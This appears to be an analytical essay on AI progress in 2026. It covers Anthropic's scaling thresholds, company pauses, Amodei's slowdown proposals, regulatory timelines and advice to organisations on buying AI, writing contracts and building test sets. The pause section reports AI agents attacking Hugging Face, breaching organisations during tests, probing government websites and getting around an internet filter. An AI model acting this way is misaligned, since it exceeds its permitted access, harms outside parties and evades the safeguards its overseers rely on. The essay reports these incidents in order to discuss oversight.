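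Anthropic's August risk report said its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. On 5 November, METR published its review of that report and found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, who helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own thresholds as its responsible scaling officer, replied for the company. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to NDTV. In his statement, quoted by ETV Bharat, he did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but promised a report on where it stood. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic later said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, 80,000 Hours reported.

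The policy doesn't specify how certain Anthropic must be that the pace of progress has doubled. METR estimates the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the best estimate has to reach 2, Anthropic narrowly missed the threshold. If a reasonable chance of a doubling is enough, Anthropic met it. If Anthropic has to be nearly certain, it fell well short. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" does, however, let Anthropic count progress it thinks is coming.

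The choice of baseline matters even more. Epoch AI's public index rose 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Doubling the earlier rate gives a threshold of about 17 points a year, barely above the pace AI had already reached by 2025, while doubling the later rate gives 31. Switching from a 2018–2024 baseline to the fastest sustained rate therefore probably made the threshold harder to reach.

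By contrast, the dispute over how much of the speed-up AI caused hardly affects this trigger, because the policy requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution. That would be true whether AI's share was 80% or 44%.

A clearer trigger would name the index, the baseline years and the required level of confidence, and give the decision to someone outside the company. Anthropic had a reason to keep the wording flexible, since a precise test written in 2025 might have saturated before it was needed. But it could still have said what happens when the evidence is unclear. The safest rule is to treat the trigger as met unless the company can show otherwise.

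Crossing the line obliges Anthropic to delay development only if it cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. The safeguards it lists include research into much stronger security, logs of all critical development work, and thorough tests for dangerous behaviour in its models.

The most useful consequence may be that outsiders review any risk report so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company may withhold information from them only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.

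### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work at least twice in 2026. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), reports by the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Company | What stopped | What came before | How long | What resumed |
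|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | The large run, followed by the release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests | Several weeks for the training environments | Not announced in detail |
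| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent got around an internet filter on 20 September | No end date given at the start | GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks for pretraining | Pretraining planned for January |

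The Press Trust of India linked OpenAI's September pause to the filter incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

These cases show that a leading company can stop expensive work quickly and survive commercially. But a pause alone fixes little, since OpenAI's filter incident came only about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. In each case, the company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A pause would be much more credible if an outside evaluator had the power to approve the restart.

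The effect of a pause also depends on what the company pauses. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and producing data, although the company had no plans to release it. Delaying pretraining slows progress more directly. If a six-week delay also moved everything else at Anthropic back six weeks, it would set the company back about a third of a doubling at a four-month doubling time. The actual setback is probably smaller, because researchers can use the time to improve the training method.

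### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises Amodei's proposal in three stages. First, AI companies would let in independent evaluators. Then companies in democratic countries would coordinate. Eventually, there would be some international coordination that included China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

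This was a change of emphasis for Anthropic. In June, the company said that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing" if it were possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* (2026) reports that Anthropic would slow down only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same, because otherwise another company would take the lead. By November, Anthropic was delaying its next model on its own, while Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

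Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five elements for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators based inside the companies
- a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop its successors
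- safety standards that a company must meet before it goes further

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the waiting period, with an exception for safety research. It finished three internal models between July and October, roughly one every five or six weeks. At that rate, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers about two models behind the newest.

The effect on speed would probably be moderate. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers at leading companies twice as productive and that this gain was doubling every five months. Engineers limited to three-month-old models would then be about 1.7 times as productive as without AI, instead of twice. The waiting period would help more by giving people time to study a model before it influences the next one.

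Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams reports that AI company employees continue to warn that the newest models may be becoming too powerful to control. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and don't think companies are on track to make one safe.

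thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That would show whether he objects mainly to the risk of losing to China or to stopping at all.

Competition authorities may also object when rival companies agree to limit what they develop. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk. A legal requirement that applied to every leading company would largely avoid this problem and would also bind companies that didn't want to slow down.

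### The case against slowing down

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with it. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI grew more slowly. Huang later testified before Congress, where he mostly said he did not know or recall, according to thezvi, who is strongly critical of him.

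Amodei's own numbers partly support the argument about rivals. He says the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay that affected only American companies would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. A few such delays could remove most of it.

Amodei replies that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as by restricting chips. On this argument, a short delay is easier to defend than a long one, and a slowdown depends partly on how well the chip restrictions work. China's reaction was also hostile. The newspaper Global Times called the first essay an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from global AI governance.

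The AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that rules for the largest companies would let them shape regulation and keep competitors out, since they can afford the most lawyers. A law could reduce these risks by exempting small developers, requiring officials to publish their reasons and allowing companies to appeal. Neither objection applies strongly to measurement or outside evaluation, which don't slow anyone down.

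### How far AI may have moved before the laws apply

The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI, which covers uses such as hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which requires leading AI developers to be more open about safety, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal site Mondaq. In Illinois, audits begin in 2028. The table measures time from early December 2026 and gives the growth in task length in brackets.

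| Rule | Applies from | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026, voluntary | – | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 0.25 (1.2-fold) | 0.1 (1.1-fold) |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | December 2027 | 3 (8-fold) | 1.7 (3.3-fold) |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | 3.3 (9.5-fold) | 1.9 (3.6-fold) |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | August 2028 | 5 (32-fold) | 2.9 (7.2-fold) |

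Under the White House accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The companies can start immediately, but the accord has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

A long lead time does less harm when a law regulates how people use AI than when it is meant to catch dangerous models during development. A hospital needs time to change its procedures, and a duty to test a medical system remains sensible whatever model it uses. But if a company kept finishing an internal model every five or six weeks, it would complete about ten before the Illinois audits began.

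Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further. That would preserve state laws passed before the federal one, though companies would have to follow more than one set of rules. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they have followed the regulations. Liability law already applies, so keeping it involves no delay.

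The best argument against acting early is that lawmakers may write a mistaken forecast into the rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy is a small example. It required dangerous-capability tests every three months and a safety margin based on how much models would improve with six times as much effective compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its methods couldn't predict that improvement with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, because frequent deadlines led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Anthropic could correct these mistakes within a year, but a legislature might have taken much longer.

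Rules that are easy to change can also be easy to weaken. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the threat that concerns it. But as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out, Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help without meeting the new threshold.

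It therefore makes sense for a law to set the duties and name who decides, and for an independent agency to update the numbers. If AI capabilities double every four months, they would double three times between the yearly reviews Anthropic has proposed, so the agency would also need the power to act sooner.

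## What businesses and public services can do

Businesses and public services can decide when to buy AI systems, what kind of contract to sign, and which preparations to make before anyone knows which forecast is right. So far, they have adopted AI much more slowly than it has improved.

### How far organisations have got

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it in any business function rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the figures. At that rate, the share doubles in about 21 months, while the length of task AI can complete doubles in about four months. The comparison is rough because a share can't exceed 100%.

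Willison (2026) averages six surveys in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* and finds that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with fewer than five. In early October, 27.6% of firms in health care and social assistance used AI, but nursing and residential care homes used it at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

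Such figures depend heavily on how the question is worded. About 12% of the largest firms reported using AI in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Between those dates, the Census Bureau switched from asking about AI in "producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function, so the two figures aren't comparable. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026.

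Many organisations also use AI without profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their employer was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings, about the same as in 2025. These answers are opinions, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

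An AI company can release a new model to all its customers on the same day. Each customer then has to connect the model to its own records, train staff, decide which mistakes are tolerable and change the steps before and after the task. Suppose a bank takes ten days to decide on a loan, and its staff spend four hours of that time writing the assessment. AI that writes the assessment instantly saves four hours, but the applicant still waits almost ten days unless the bank also changes how it approves loans.

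### Buying now or in six months

Suppose an AI system costs $1.2 million now and will cost $600,000 in six months. Waiting saves $600,000, but the organisation loses whatever the system would have brought in during those months. Waiting therefore pays only if the system would bring in less than

($1,200,000 − $600,000) / 6 = $100,000 a month

after running costs. If there is only an even chance that the price halves, and otherwise it stays the same, the expected saving is $300,000 and the limit falls to $50,000 a month.

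How fast AI prices fall depends on what the buyer is paying for. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 list prices and found that models already on sale got only about 7% cheaper a year. After adjusting for rising capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from about 10% to 59%.

Estimates of how fast prices fall are much higher when they track the cheapest model that can reach a fixed benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The table applies each rate to the $1.2 million.

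| Estimate | Fall in price per year | $1.2 million after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, models already on sale | 7% | $1.16 million |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 40% | $930,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $380,000 to $540,000 |
| Epoch AI | 9- to 900-fold | $40,000 to $400,000 |

The price an organisation pays could plausibly halve in six months if it needs a fixed level of quality and can switch to the cheapest model that provides it, but not if it stays with one model. Even the adjusted price in Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

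The cost of a whole system is also unlikely to halve, because installation and training don't get cheaper as fast as AI use does. If AI use accounts for half of the $1.2 million, the total can halve only if AI becomes free. If the price of AI use fell tenfold a year, the system would cost about $790,000 after six months. Waiting would save about $410,000, so it would be worthwhile only if the system would bring in less than about $68,000 a month.

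The price per finished task may not fall when the price per token does. Newer models often use more tokens per task. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. In the thesis *MALBO* (2025), Qwen-3 cost less per token than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more to run on the same set of tests. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the newest models was rising threefold to 18-fold a year.

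Evidence conflicts on whether the price per completed task is falling. Zhu found no clear fall, but had to apply token counts from summer 2026 to earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers for a price per completed task, or measure it in a trial. About one in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI.

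### Measures that hold up at any pace

Some preparations are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow, though none of them is free.

| Measure | Forecast error it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short contracts | Expecting today's prices and models to last | Lost discounts, and exposure to price rises |
| Ability to change supplier | Betting on the wrong company | Extra engineering, and regular tests of a second model |
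| The organisation's own test set | Mistaking benchmark gains for gains in its own work | Experts' time to write and mark the tasks |
| Staff who can check AI output | Expecting AI to become reliable too soon | Salaries, training and slower output |
| Earlier cyber defence | Expecting AI-assisted attacks too late | Money spent sooner, and some disruption |

Short contracts aren't always cheaper. Suppose a firm's AI use costs $100,000 a year at list price, and a supplier offers a 30% discount for a three-year commitment, bringing the total to $210,000. Renewing annually is cheaper only if the price falls by more than about 34% a year. At Zhu's adjusted rate of 40% a year, renewing annually would cost $196,000 over the three years. If the firm stayed with the same model and the price fell 7% a year, it would cost about $280,000.

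Half of the total change in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and small versions of GPT-5 appeared. A short contract therefore saves money mainly for a firm that can switch models. A long contract protects a firm better if prices rise because computing power is scarce. A firm can sign a long contract for the amount it is sure to need and short contracts for the rest.

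Being able to switch suppliers also helps when one holds back its new models, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Customers who had built everything around Anthropic's tools had to wait or rebuild.

If a public service names a particular model in a tender that takes a year, that model will be out of date before the contract starts. A better tender lists the tasks and a pass mark, and lets the supplier substitute a newer model that passes the same test.

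Security is the most urgent measure, because AI is quickly getting better at hacking and security projects can take a year or more. If AI improves slowly, the work still protects against human attackers.

### Building and rerunning a test set

A useful test set might contain 100 jobs the organisation has already done, with the common kinds represented in proportion and personal data removed. Before anyone sees a model's answers, experienced staff write down what counts as an acceptable result. They then mark the results without knowing which model produced them. The set should include some jobs that current models fail, so that better models can score higher. It should also stay off the internet, where it could end up in training data.

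In a test of 100 tasks, a small difference between two models' scores is weak evidence that one is better. If a model completes 80 of the tasks, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Running both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise. If a new model completes 15 tasks that the old one failed, but fails 5 that the old one completed, its score is 10 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 19 points. A model that makes no serious errors in 100 tasks could still make them in about 3% of cases. That rate is too high for prescribing medicines but probably fine for drafting meeting notes.

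The organisation should also calculate the cost per accepted result. Suppose each attempt costs $2 for the AI and $15 for a quarter of an hour's checking, and staff accept 72 results out of 100. Each accepted result then costs $1,700 / 72, or $23.61. Halving the price of the AI lowers that only to $22.22. If a new model costs twice as much but gets 82 results accepted, each accepted result costs $23.17, slightly less than with the old model. The saving from the new model is larger if staff have to redo rejected results by hand.

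These calculations hold only if somebody can recognise a bad result. AI-written code can pass automatic tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it, so an organisation without such people could accept a lot of poor work. In a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), about 74% of business owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it. The survey covered only alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so other small firms may differ.

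### Hiring and training

A firm can change its AI supplier in months, but it may need years to train an accountant or a nurse. The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records from the company ADP and found no widespread job losses across the US economy. But in occupations highly exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15% a year earlier. About half of the gap reflects growth in the less exposed jobs. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of this age group rose about 10% in those jobs and fell about 11% in the highly exposed ones.

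The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It was largest where people use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, which weakens the argument that high rates caused it.

There is also considerable evidence that AI is not the main cause. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use. Tedeschi (2026) points out in *AI, work from home, and the young-graduate job market* that employment has also fallen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to have exposed jobs. Tedeschi thinks remote work is part of the reason, because new staff learn less when they aren't in the office with colleagues. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after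 accounting for remote work.

Canadian data don't fit the AI explanation well either. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, the hiring rate for people under 30 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. AI may well explain part of the American gap, but nobody knows how much, so the evidence is too weak to justify ending a training programme.

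Employers' own forecasts of job cuts have also been poor. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, yet 39% expected a reduction in the coming year.

Suppose a public laboratory has 60 qualified staff. Six leave each year, and six trainees who started three years earlier replace them. If the laboratory takes no trainees in 2027 and 2028, nobody qualifies in 2030 or 2031, and the number of qualified staff falls to 48. If AI can do a fifth of the work by then, stopping recruitment will have saved money. If it can't, the laboratory will have to compete for experienced people with every other employer that stopped training them. Taking three trainees a year in 2027 and 2028 would leave 54 qualified staff, which would limit both the possible shortage and the possible surplus.

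Trainees also need a different kind of practice, because many professions teach beginners through routine work, which employers often give to AI first. If trainees do some of this work without AI and then compare their results with the AI's, they can learn to recognise its mistakes.

### A quarterly review

At the recent pace of progress, an annual review may come too late. The table shows one possible set of indicators, with example values. Each organisation should set its own values based on how long it needs to respond.

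| Indicator | Change that alters the plan | Prepared action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the organisation's own tests | Above 80% on one kind of work, in two runs | Use AI for that work, with checks | Head of the department that answers for mistakes |
| Cost per accepted result | Another supplier is at least 20% cheaper | Switch or renegotiate | Finance director |
| Length of hacking task AI can complete | Reaches the trigger level | Start the next stage of security work | Head of security, with a budget approved in advance |
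| AI output waiting for a check | More than one week's work | Stop expanding AI use and train more checkers | Head of operations |

The 80% pass mark applies to work where staff can easily catch and correct errors. A hospital would need a far higher pass mark for anything that affects treatment, and the person responsible for patient safety should be able to stop the use of AI at any time. Between reviews, the organisation should rerun its tests whenever a supplier replaces the model.

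The share of competitors using AI is a poor trigger for changing plans, because it doesn't show whether they benefit and can jump when a survey changes its question. Employment data are more useful for annual hiring plans. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates its payroll figures every month, but it shows only a correlation between AI exposure and employment, so one bad month is no reason to cancel a trainee intake.

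The person who chose an AI system shouldn't be the only one judging whether it works. Someone from another department can run the tests and report the results, including the failures, before the budget holder decides. If the results are inconclusive, the organisation can extend the trial to a few more teams for one quarter and limit the amount it commits.
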